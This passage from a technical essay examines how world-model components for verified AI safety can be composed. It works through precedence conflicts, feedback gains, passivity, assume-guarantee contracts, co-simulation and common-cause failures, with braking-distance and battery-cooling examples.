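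The closest thing to a component library on ARIA's page comes from a team that interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library and mathematical models of their processes. Ammann also promises a "library of composability results", which would contain theorems about when parts can be combined rather than the parts themselves. The programme provides no evidence yet of how often components in a large library interact badly.

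### Carrying the rules over

The translation below is an extrapolation from telephone features, since neither ARIA nor Dalrymple and colleagues propose DFC as a pattern for a library of world-model components. It covers the simplest arrangement, in which a prediction passes along a chain of components, each of which may correct it.

| Rule in DFC | Equivalent rule for world models |
|---|---|
| a box with nothing to do can't be noticed (transparency) | a component that doesn't apply leaves the prediction unchanged |
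| a box has no information about what is at the other end of its calls (context independence) | a component reads only the quantities in its declared interface |
| each feature's data is private | no component can read or change another's parameters |
| the router chooses and orders the boxes | an assembler, separate from the components, chooses and orders them |
| engineers declare precedence between boxes | the library's maintainers declare precedence between corrections |

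**Transparency** has to cover a prediction's uncertainty as well as its value. Suppose μ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. A snow component should change nothing in July, but if its programmer stored friction as a single number, it will replace the two possibilities with their average, 0.5. The model then predicts that the car will stop in 91.7 metres, within the 93-metre limit. If μ is really 0.4, the car needs 114.7 metres, so the average hides a one-in-two chance of exceeding the limit.

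DFC relies on programmers to make each box transparent, but a library could enforce transparency. Each component would come with a separate condition, such as "there is snow on the road", and a standard wrapper would test it. If the condition were false, the wrapper would return the prediction unchanged, without running the component. This would also help with learned components, since a neural network trained to produce a correction will rarely output exactly zero. The wrapper wouldn't help if the condition itself were wrong.

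**Context independence** means that a wet-road component receives the coefficient of friction and the wetness of the road, but no list of the components that ran before it. ARIA's *Compositional World Modelling TA1.1 Theory Programme Discussion Report* (2024) describes one approach that also makes interfaces central, as an axis of the mathematical framework.

This rule makes components harder to specify. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes two WordPress plug-ins, one that looks for the tag "[:weather:]" and one that looks for the smiley ":]". If the smiley plug-in runs first, it converts the end of the weather tag, and the other plug-in no longer recognises it. Specifications that assume the author's original text would rule out running the plug-ins in a chain, but specifications that allow for any earlier change can guarantee almost nothing about what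 happens to that text. Similarly, "multiply by 0.6" may be correct for the friction of a dry road, but a component can't detect whether an earlier one has already altered the number it receives.

**Private parameters** prevent a tyre component from overwriting the wet-road component's 0.6. Auditors would still need to see the number, because experts have to check it. Privacy can also hide a shared source of error. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation for two redundant safeguards. If each fails at most once in n cases and the failures are independent, both fail at most once in n² cases, or once in 10,000 for n = 100. If both safeguards depend on one faulty measurement, they might fail together once in 100. Each component would therefore have to declare where its parameters came from, even though other components couldn't use those parameters.

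**The assembler** has a harder job than DFC's router, which can look up a customer's subscriptions. The assembler could include every component that might apply and rely on transparency, as DFC's router does with forwarding boxes, so that it wouldn't have to determine whether the road was wet. But it can't include a component that nobody has written. A telephone customer who doesn't subscribe to Voice Mail doesn't have it, but a road can be icy even if the library has no ice component. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover every future effect relevant to the safety specification, and rules for connecting components can't establish that the model does so.

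**Precedence** might be easier to check than it is in DFC. If components are simple formulas, a program can often prove whether their order matters, as it can for NetKAT policies. For example, two components that each multiply friction by a fixed number give the same result in either order. The library could require its maintainers to declare an order for each pair unless the program proves that the order doesn't matter.

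### One car and two stopping distances

Suppose the base model gives a friction coefficient of 0.8. A wet-road component multiplies it by 0.6, and another raises any value below 0.5 to 0.5. The car is travelling at 30 metres per second.

| Order | Friction after one component | Friction after both | Stopping distance | Within 93 metres? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wet road, then floor | 0.48 | 0.50 | 91.7 m | yes |
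| floor, then wet road | 0.80 | 0.48 | 95.6 m | no |

The verifier would approve the car in one order and reject it in the other. Neither component breaks the rules. Each reads only its interface, keeps its parameter private and would leave the prediction unchanged when the component didn't apply.

The two orders give different results only when μ is below 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. If the floor comes last, the result is the larger of 0.6μ and 0.5. If it comes first, the result is the larger of 0.6μ and 0.3. A team that tested the pair on a road with a coefficient of 0.9 would get 84.9 metres in either order and might conclude that the order didn't matter.

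A third component makes the choice of order matter more. If worn tyres multiply friction by 0.9, the six possible orders of the three components produce three different distances: 91.7 metres in two orders, 101.9 in one and 106.2 in the other three.

A declared order makes the prediction reproducible, provided it covers every pair of components whose order matters. It also lets an auditor who disagrees with the predicted distance find the declaration responsible. Without a declared order, two teams could use the same components and reach opposite conclusions about the same car.

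Tests supplied with each component could expose the conflict. Kästner and colleagues suggest that each plug-in come with a test that it should pass whatever else is installed. The wet-road component's test might require a dry coefficient of 0.8 to become 0.48, while the floor's test might require the final value to be at least 0.5. The two tests can't both pass, because the wet-road test fails if the floor comes last and the floor's test fails if the floor comes first. The maintainers would learn that the two components interact, but they would still have to find out which result is right.

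### Which order is true of the road?

The right order depends on what the floor represents. If engineers measured this road in heavy rain and never found a coefficient below 0.5, the floor should come last. If the floor corrects a sensor that sometimes reports impossibly low values for dry roads, it should come before the wet-road component. Both orders may also be wrong. If standing water has reduced the coefficient to 0.3, the car needs 152.9 metres to stop.

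Telephone engineers faced similar choices, but they could make an order correct by choosing it. If a provider puts Voice Mail before forwarding, its service works that way, and subscribers who may dislike the decision can still learn what to expect. An order declared in a world-model library can still be wrong, because the declaration has no effect on what is being modeled, such as a road's grip.

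This difference also gives modellers an advantage, because they can measure. AT&T could not have determined by experiment whose voice mail should answer a forwarded call. In the braking example, the car would slow at 4.9 m/s² if the coefficient is 0.50 and at 4.7 m/s² if it is 0.48, so a careful test on the wet road could distinguish them. The result would apply only to the conditions tested, so Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system in use for signs that the model is wrong and having a backup system ready to take over. However, if the monitor first detects that the road is slippery during an emergency stop, the backup may take over too late.

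Modellers can also borrow Zave's remedy for telephone numbers that identified both a person and a device, which was to give each its own address. A library could treat "dry friction" and "current friction" as separate quantities. The wet-road component would read dry friction and write current friction, and the floor's author would have to state which of the two the floor limits. The interfaces would then determine the order in which the components run. The author could still choose the wrong quantity, but an expert can check a claim about wet roads more easily than an instruction that one component must run before another.

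If nobody knows the right order, the model could keep both. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend something similar for human behaviour, where the model specifies a set of possibilities and the verifier has to confirm that the system is safe under every one. A verifier that checked both orders would reject the 93-metre claim. But if the order of n components is unknown, the verifier might have to consider n! orders, and the set would still omit the road with standing water.

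Modellers can't avoid this by always choosing the lowest friction. That is cautious when calculating whether the car can stop in time. But when calculating how closely it may follow another vehicle, it is dangerous to underestimate how quickly the vehicle in front can stop, so the cautious choice is a high estimate of that vehicle's grip.

The more often the model is wrong, the weaker the final guarantee. In Dalrymple and colleagues' simple example, if the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is actually safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 100, this is about 90 per cent. But a wrong precedence declaration can make the friction estimate wrong at every step until the road dries, rather than occasionally and at random, so a small ε based on average weather would give false confidence on a wet day.

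Some researchers make strong claims for composition itself. Manifund's funding proposal *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI* says that models built from a kind of Petri net, a diagram of how a system moves between states, "can be trusted structurally". A sound structure can ensure that the parts fit together and that the combined prediction follows from them, but it can't establish that the wet-road factor is 0.6. Ammann expects that verification of scientific models may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A model with the floor in the wrong place could pass a consistency check, because its parts need not contradict each other.

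### Components that nobody can specify

The wet-road component at least has a formula that an expert can question. Many components would come from machine learning, and Kästner and colleagues point out that people often use machine learning because nobody can write the specification. A model that describes photographs has no standard that makes each output either right or wrong, as a tax program does, and its developers expect some mistakes.

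Kästner and colleagues discuss an image-captioning system that Nushi and others studied in 2017. One model lists the objects in a picture, another uses the list to write 500 plausible sentences, and a third chooses the best. For a picture of a teddy bear, the object detector reported a computer that wasn't there, and the caption put the bear on top of it. When the researchers corrected the detector's output, the caption got worse and described a person holding the bear, although the detector had reported no person.

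These three models are already isolated much as DFC's boxes are. They exchange limited messages and can't alter each other's internals. Kästner and colleagues say such isolation is common in machine-learning systems. It didn't prevent the fault, because a trained model may learn to compensate for its neighbours' usual mistakes.

The same thing could happen with friction. Suppose a road's true friction coefficient is 0.8 when dry and 0.54 when wet, but the base model estimates the dry value as 0.9. A wet-road component trained to make the final prediction accurate will learn a factor of 0.6, since 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If somebody then corrects the base model to 0.8, the chain gives 0.48, and the predicted stopping distance rises from the correct 84.9 metres to 95.6. The right factor for the corrected base model is 0.675.

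The wet-road component never read anything outside its interface, but its parameter had absorbed the base model's error during training. A library of learned components would therefore need a rule that DFC didn't need. Developers should train and test each component against measurements of the quantity it predicts, not only against the output of a whole chain. This is feasible for wet friction, but less so for quantities that nobody can observe directly.

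Later work has looked for ways to verify systems whose parts lack specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues call this "compositional verification without compositional specifications" and cite a 2022 paper by Seshia and others. The techniques in that paper automatically divide a system into components and infer a contract for each, stating what the component assumes and what it guarantees. Seshia and others also recommend specifying safety for the whole system where possible. For example, engineers can define a safe distance between vehicles even if they can't define correct object recognition. Both methods help to verify a particular car, but a contract inferred for a component in that car might not hold when somebody reuses the component elsewhere.

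Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using language models to write world models as probabilistic programs, which people can read and audit. An expert could see that a program imposes a floor of 0.5 and ask whether that floor is meant for dry or wet roads. They think the main difficulty would be making such programs predict accurately.

Physical processes can also connect components that exchange no messages. In another example from Kästner and colleagues, a heater, a ceiling fan and an automatic window each have their own controller, but all affect the temperature of the same room. A full specification of the heater's effect would have to include the movement of air, the layout of the house and the behaviour of the other devices. Kästner and colleagues quote Michael Jackson, DFC's co-inventor, who said at a seminar that "the physical world has no compositionality." They still think such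 systems must be divided into parts, because people can't understand them whole, and they say that imperfect divisions work most of the time.

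## What can replace the chain when components influence each other?

A wet-road component can correct a friction estimate in a chain because the estimate has no effect on the rain. But many physical components affect each other. A battery heats the coolant around it while the coolant cools the battery, so neither belongs before the other in a chain.

Suppose the battery is at 40°C, the coolant is at 20°C, and both have the same heat capacity. In each time step, enough heat flows to change each temperature by half the difference between them. A program could update the two components in three ways.

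| Update | Battery | Coolant | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| both, using the old temperatures | 30°C | 30°C | 60 |
| battery first, then coolant | 30°C | 25°C | 55 |
| coolant first, then battery | 35°C | 30°C | 65 |

The temperatures added up to 60 at the start, and they still should, since no heat enters or leaves. Updating the battery first destroys some heat, and updating the coolant first creates some, so both orders are wrong.

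### When a disturbance comes back larger

Mutual influence also creates feedback. A component's gain is the largest factor by which it can multiply a change in its input. Suppose warming the coolant by 1°C warms the battery by 0.9°C, while warming the battery by 1°C warms the coolant by 1.2°C, because the pump works harder and adds heat. Each component is stable by itself, since a limited change in its input produces a limited change in its output.

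In a chain, a disturbance of 1°C would become 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08°C and stop there. In a loop, it returns to the first component and grows by 8 per cent in every round, so it doubles in about nine rounds (1.08⁹ ≈ 2) and is ten times its original size after thirty. Engineers would not discover this growth by testing the two components separately.

The **small-gain condition** excludes this by requiring the product of the gains around a loop to be less than 1. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the two gains, d₁ and d₂ the sizes of the disturbances that enter from outside, and e₁ and e₂ the sizes of the total signals that each component receives. Then

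e₁ ≤ d₁ + γ₂e₂ and e₂ ≤ d₂ + γ₁e₁

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

(1 − γ₁γ₂)e₁ ≤ d₁ + γ₂d₂

If γ₁γ₂ is less than 1, dividing by 1 − γ₁γ₂ gives a limit on e₁. The limit may still be large. With gains of 0.9 and 1.0, it is ten times the sum of the disturbances.

*Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) proves the theorem in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. This version doesn't assume that the loop's equations have a solution. It bounds the size of any solution that exists, but showing that one exists requires a separate proof.

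Larger systems contain loops within loops. *Compositional small-gain and small-phase stability analysis* (2026) describes a method that starts with the gains of the smallest parts, calculates a limit on the gain of each group, and checks the condition at every loop on the way up. It also offers a test based on phase, which measures how far a component's output lags behind its input in a repeating cycle. A loop may pass this test even if it fails the one based on gain.

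Checking pairs of components is not enough in a network. Suppose three components each affect the other two with a gain of 0.6. The gains in each pair multiply to only 0.36. But if a disturbance of size 1 reaches all three at once, each receives 0.6 from both of the others, or 1.2 in total, and the disturbance grows. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, therefore put a condition on the whole table of gains. In the simplest case, the table's spectral radius, the long-run growth factor, must be less than 1, and in this example it is 1.2.

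The maintainers of a library might prefer to cap every component's gain so that nobody had to analyse the assembled network. If n components can all affect one another, the cap would have to be below 1/(n − 1), which is 0.01 for 101 components. Even a cap of 1, which is enough for a simple ring, would exclude the coolant component, whose gain is 1.2, though it would be safe with a battery whose gain was 0.8 because the product, 0.96, is below 1.

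A cap would also exclude accurate models of things that really grow, such as epidemics. A battery can overheat in a runaway loop, and a world model that ruled this out would hide the danger. The small-gain condition is therefore more useful as a check on an assembled model than as a rule for admitting components. If a loop fails the check, the modellers have to find out whether the growth is real or comes from a mistake in connecting the parts.

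### Components that exchange energy

Modellers can allow high gains if the components exchange something that the connection conserves, such as energy. A component is **passive** if it can't give out more energy than it had stored at the start plus what it has since received. An electrical transformer that multiplies voltage by ten has a gain of ten but is still passive, because it divides the current by ten.

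Port-Hamiltonian models build passivity into their equations. A port is a pair of variables, u and y, whose product is power, such as voltage and current. *Port-Hamiltonian Systems Beyond Joules* (2026), a review of these models, gives the standard form:

ẋ = (J − R)∇H + gu, y = gᵀ∇H

Here x is the component's state, ẋ is its rate of change, and H is the stored energy. The vector ∇H contains the rate at which H changes with each part of the state. J describes how energy moves inside the component, R describes how effects such as friction remove it, and g connects the state to the port.

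The proof that passivity survives when two components are connected has three steps.

1. **One component.** Its energy changes at the rate ∇Hᵀẋ = ∇HᵀJ∇H − ∇HᵀR∇H + yᵀu. The term with J is zero because J is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign. The term with R can't add energy. The stored energy therefore rises no faster than the power yᵀu that enters through the port.
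2. **The connection.** Give the second component the port variables u′ and y′, and set u = −y′ and u′ = y. The total power entering the two components through their ports is then −yᵀy′ + y′ᵀy = 0, so whatever leaves one enters the other.
3. **The whole.** Adding the two energy inequalities shows that H + H′ can't rise. If the pair has another port to the outside, the total can rise no faster than the power entering there.

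*Energy-Preserving and Passivity-Consistent Numerical Discretization of Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (2017) uses this connection rule. According to *Port-Hamiltonian nonlinear systems* (2024), any number of port-Hamiltonian components can be joined as long as the connection conserves power. The combined system is also port-Hamiltonian, and its energy is the sum of the components' energies. A library could therefore accept new components without checking every loop.

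The proof works only if the model includes every source of energy. Otherwise, a component can give out more energy than the equations allow, as could happen if the model left out the electricity that the pump draws. The guarantee also covers only the total amount of energy, so a battery can release all its chemical energy in a fire and still be passive.

*Port-Hamiltonian Systems Beyond Joules* covers applications in which H is not a physical energy. The mathematics is the same, but outside physics no law ensures that what leaves one component enters the next, so modellers have to show that this holds for the quantity they chose.

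Two papers describe technical limits. Kirchhoff (2026), in *Interconnection of port-Hamiltonian systems is not dynamical*, shows that eliminating the port variables to simplify a connected system's equations can introduce extra solutions. This can happen only if the rules that route power change with the state, and never with equations of the form above. *Port-Hamiltonian formulation of energy-based modeling frameworks* (2026) finds that a connected system stays port-Hamiltonian but may lose a more specialised structure that its parts shared.

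### Contracts that depend on each other

Some safety requirements have little to do with gain or energy. An engineer may simply want the battery to stay below 45°C, which a **contract** can guarantee under stated assumptions. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) likens contracts to component datasheets. In a chain, the engineer checks that each component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumption. In a loop, the argument becomes circular. Take these two contracts:

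- **battery**: if the coolant stays below 30°C, the battery stays below 45°C;
- **coolant**: if the battery stays below 45°C, the coolant stays below 30°C.

The contracts do not ensure that the battery and coolant stay cool. A battery at 80°C with coolant at 70°C also satisfies both contracts, because each assumption is false, so neither component has to meet its guarantee.

The reasoning becomes sound if both components also start within their limits and each guarantee outlasts its assumption by some fixed time δ. For example, if the coolant has stayed below 30°C up to now, the battery will stay below 45°C for at least another second. If the coolant's guarantee also extends by a second, both limits hold for the first second, then for the next, and so on without end. *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) uses this kind of induction.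 The extra time must not shrink towards zero, because gains of half a second, a quarter, an eighth and so on would never add up to more than one second.

Starting within the limits is not enough by itself. Suppose two quantities x and y start at zero and change at the rates

ẋ = 2√y and ẏ = 2√x

If either x or y stays at zero, so does the other, which means both contracts hold. Both assumptions are also true at the start. But x = y = t² satisfies the equations, so both quantities can leave zero together. No δ exists here, because x can start to move as soon as y does.

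According to *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023), circular reasoning can fail when rates of change respond this abruptly to the state. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) likewise finds that, in systems that mix gradual change with sudden jumps, an ordinary contract is enough for a chain, but feedback generally needs a stronger one.

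An engineer also has to find limits that work together. If the coolant can't stay below 30°C next to a battery at 45°C, the engineer has to change one limit, which may invalidate the other. *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020) says that designing contracts, especially for circular reasoning, is much harder than using existing ones.

*Pacti* (2023) describes software that calculates a system's contract from those of its parts, using the general theory that Albert Benveniste and others developed. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) addresses how to find contracts that components can meet.

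### Joining simulators

A contract may guarantee that the battery stays below 45°C without predicting its temperature at noon. To predict that temperature, engineers run simulators, which often come from different companies. The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) is an open standard for connecting them. The Modelica Association introduced it in 2010, and more than 200 tools support it, according to *FMI Meets SystemC* (2025). Each simulator becomes a unit with inputs and outputs. A master program sets the inputs, advances the units by one time step, and reads the outputs.

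Lacoursière and Härdin (2018) point out in *FMIGo! A runtime environment for FMI based simulation* that the FMI standard doesn't define the mathematics of advancing separate units through time, which leaves that choice to the master program. Two master programs could therefore use the same battery and coolant units but follow different rows of the table above.

Broman, Brooks and colleagues (2013), in *Determinate composition of FMUs for co-simulation*, addressed this with an algorithm for the master program. Its results don't depend on arbitrary matters such as the units' names. The survey *Co-simulation* (2017) lists what the algorithm needs from each unit:

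- **immediate dependencies**: which outputs respond at once to which inputs, so that the master can read and set values in a suitable order;
- **step-size prediction**: how far the unit can advance before something happens that requires an exchange, so that all the units can take the same step;
- **saved states**: a copy of the unit's condition, so that the master can go back and try again.

An engineer can then repeat a simulation and get the same answer, but only if every unit's developer supplies these abilities. A repeatable answer can still be wrong. Suppose the master always updates the battery and coolant together but uses a time step twice as long. Each temperature now changes by the whole difference between them, so the battery falls to 20°C and the coolant rises to 40°C. They swap back in the next step and keep swapping forever. Real batteries don't do this, even though the simulation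 is deterministic and conserves heat.

Some components also need each other's values at the same moment. If one calculates x = 0.5y + 1 and the other calculates y = 0.5x + 1, neither can go first, so a program has to solve the equations together to get x = y = 2. *Towards an FMI Layered Standard for DAE* (2026) notes that in one of FMI's modes, Model Exchange, a unit has to solve all such equations internally before it returns a result. The paper proposes giving the surrounding program access to them. In prototypes, this substantially improved the precision and robustness of simulation and optimisation.

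### Which properties survive composition?

Two connected simulators can't always be used as a single simulator in a larger model. *Compositional System Modeling with Interfaces COSMOI* calls most models "fundamentally non-compositional" for this reason. Category theorists have tried to define systems and connections so that connecting systems always produces another system of the same kind.

Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, offer a general framework for components that influence each other. It separates systems from their interfaces and from the patterns that connect them. Some patterns send one system's output to another's input. Others let two systems share a variable, such as the heat flow between a battery and its coolant, without making either one the sender.

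The framework doesn't make every property of the parts carry over to the whole. Libkind and Myers say that researchers can often derive some of a composite system's behaviours from those of its components, but can't always derive all of them. The precise results concern particular properties.

*The steady states of coupled dynamical systems compose according to matrix arithmetic* (Spivak, 2015) shows how to calculate the states in which a connected system does not change. Each component has a matrix of the number of steady states for every combination of input and output. To connect components in series, you multiply their matrices. To close a loop, you add up the diagonal entries of the product.

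For example, a copier takes its input, 0 or 1, as its next state, and an inverter takes the opposite value. Both output their current state. Their matrices are

copier = [1 0; 0 1] and inverter = [0 1; 1 0]

Each component has a steady state for any fixed input. When components form a loop, the number of steady states is the sum of the diagonal of their matrix product. This sum is 2 for a loop of two copiers and 0 for a loop of one copier and one inverter, so the second loop never settles. The steady states of a composed system can therefore still be calculated, but composition doesn't ensure that any exist.

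*Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems (Extended Abstract)* (Myers, 2020) extends the result to a system's possible histories (trajectories) and repeating cycles (periodic orbits). In its example, foxes eat rabbits and breed faster when they have more to eat. A modeller could find how the rabbits would respond to every possible history of the foxes, and vice versa, then keep the pairs of histories that match. By the theorem, this gives the same solutions as solving the combined equations.

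Stability is not on this list. The loop with gains of 0.9 and 1.2 has a steady state with no disturbance, which the calculation would find, but even the slightest disturbance would grow.

**Safety and stability certificates.** Capucci and Myers, whose work ARIA also funds, give connections their own certificates in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026). A component's certificate shows that if its state is safe and its input meets the assumption, its next state will also be safe. A connection's certificate shows that the components' guarantees, together with the assumptions about the outside world, satisfy every component's assumptions. If all these certificates hold, the whole system is safe in the same sense. This reasoning works even when components are connected in a loop, because each guarantee follows from the present state and is used to show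 that the next state is safe.

Stability needs a further check. Each component tends to return to rest, but its connections may weaken that tendency. Capucci and Myers call the amount lost "slack", and slacks add up as the system grows. The whole system is stable only if enough of the tendency remains. The loop with a gain of 1.08 is unstable, so it can't pass this check. Capucci and Myers give a worked example of two systems joined in sequence, and they leave practical tools for future work.

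*Safety of layered control systems via control barrier morphisms* (2026) proves a related theorem about combining different kinds of certificates. One component may have a proof that it never leaves a safe region, and another a proof that it settles down. Under the paper's stated assumptions, the two combine into a certificate for the whole system, and the method extends to any number of systems.

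### A fault that no port shows

Redundant parts can share a cause of failure, like the two safeguards that relied on one faulty measurement. Suppose a cooling pump and its backup each fail 1 per cent of the time. If storms can stop both pumps at once, a model that treats their failures as independent will predict too few joint failures.

A storm can matter even if it causes few of the failures. In the table below, the storm always stops both pumps, and all other failures are independent.

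| Share of each pump's failures due to storms | Time for which both pumps have failed |
|---|---|
| none | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.02% |
| half | 0.50% |
| all | 1.00% |

None of the disciplines above would reveal the connection. The pumps exchange no signals or energy, so there is no loop gain to measure and no port through which power could flow. Each pump can meet its own contract, and a deterministic simulation would produce the same mistaken figure every time.

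Composition can even introduce the mistake. When Capucci and Myers place two random systems side by side without connecting them, they combine the probabilities as though the systems were independent. This is the natural definition, but a model that leaves out the storm then assumes independence without stating it.

Modellers can correct this by adding the storm as a component connected to each pump, if they think to include it. If they know only that each pump fails 1 per cent of the time, the probability that both fail together could be anything from 0 to 1 per cent. A cautious verifier would have to use 1 per cent, so the backup pump would add nothing to the guarantee.

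Testing the pumps separately wouldn't help, because each fails 1 per cent of the time in every row of the table. Engineers would need records of both pumps over the same periods. In 10,000 periods, they would expect one joint failure if the pumps are independent and two if storms cause 1 in 100 failures, a difference too small to tell the two cases apart.
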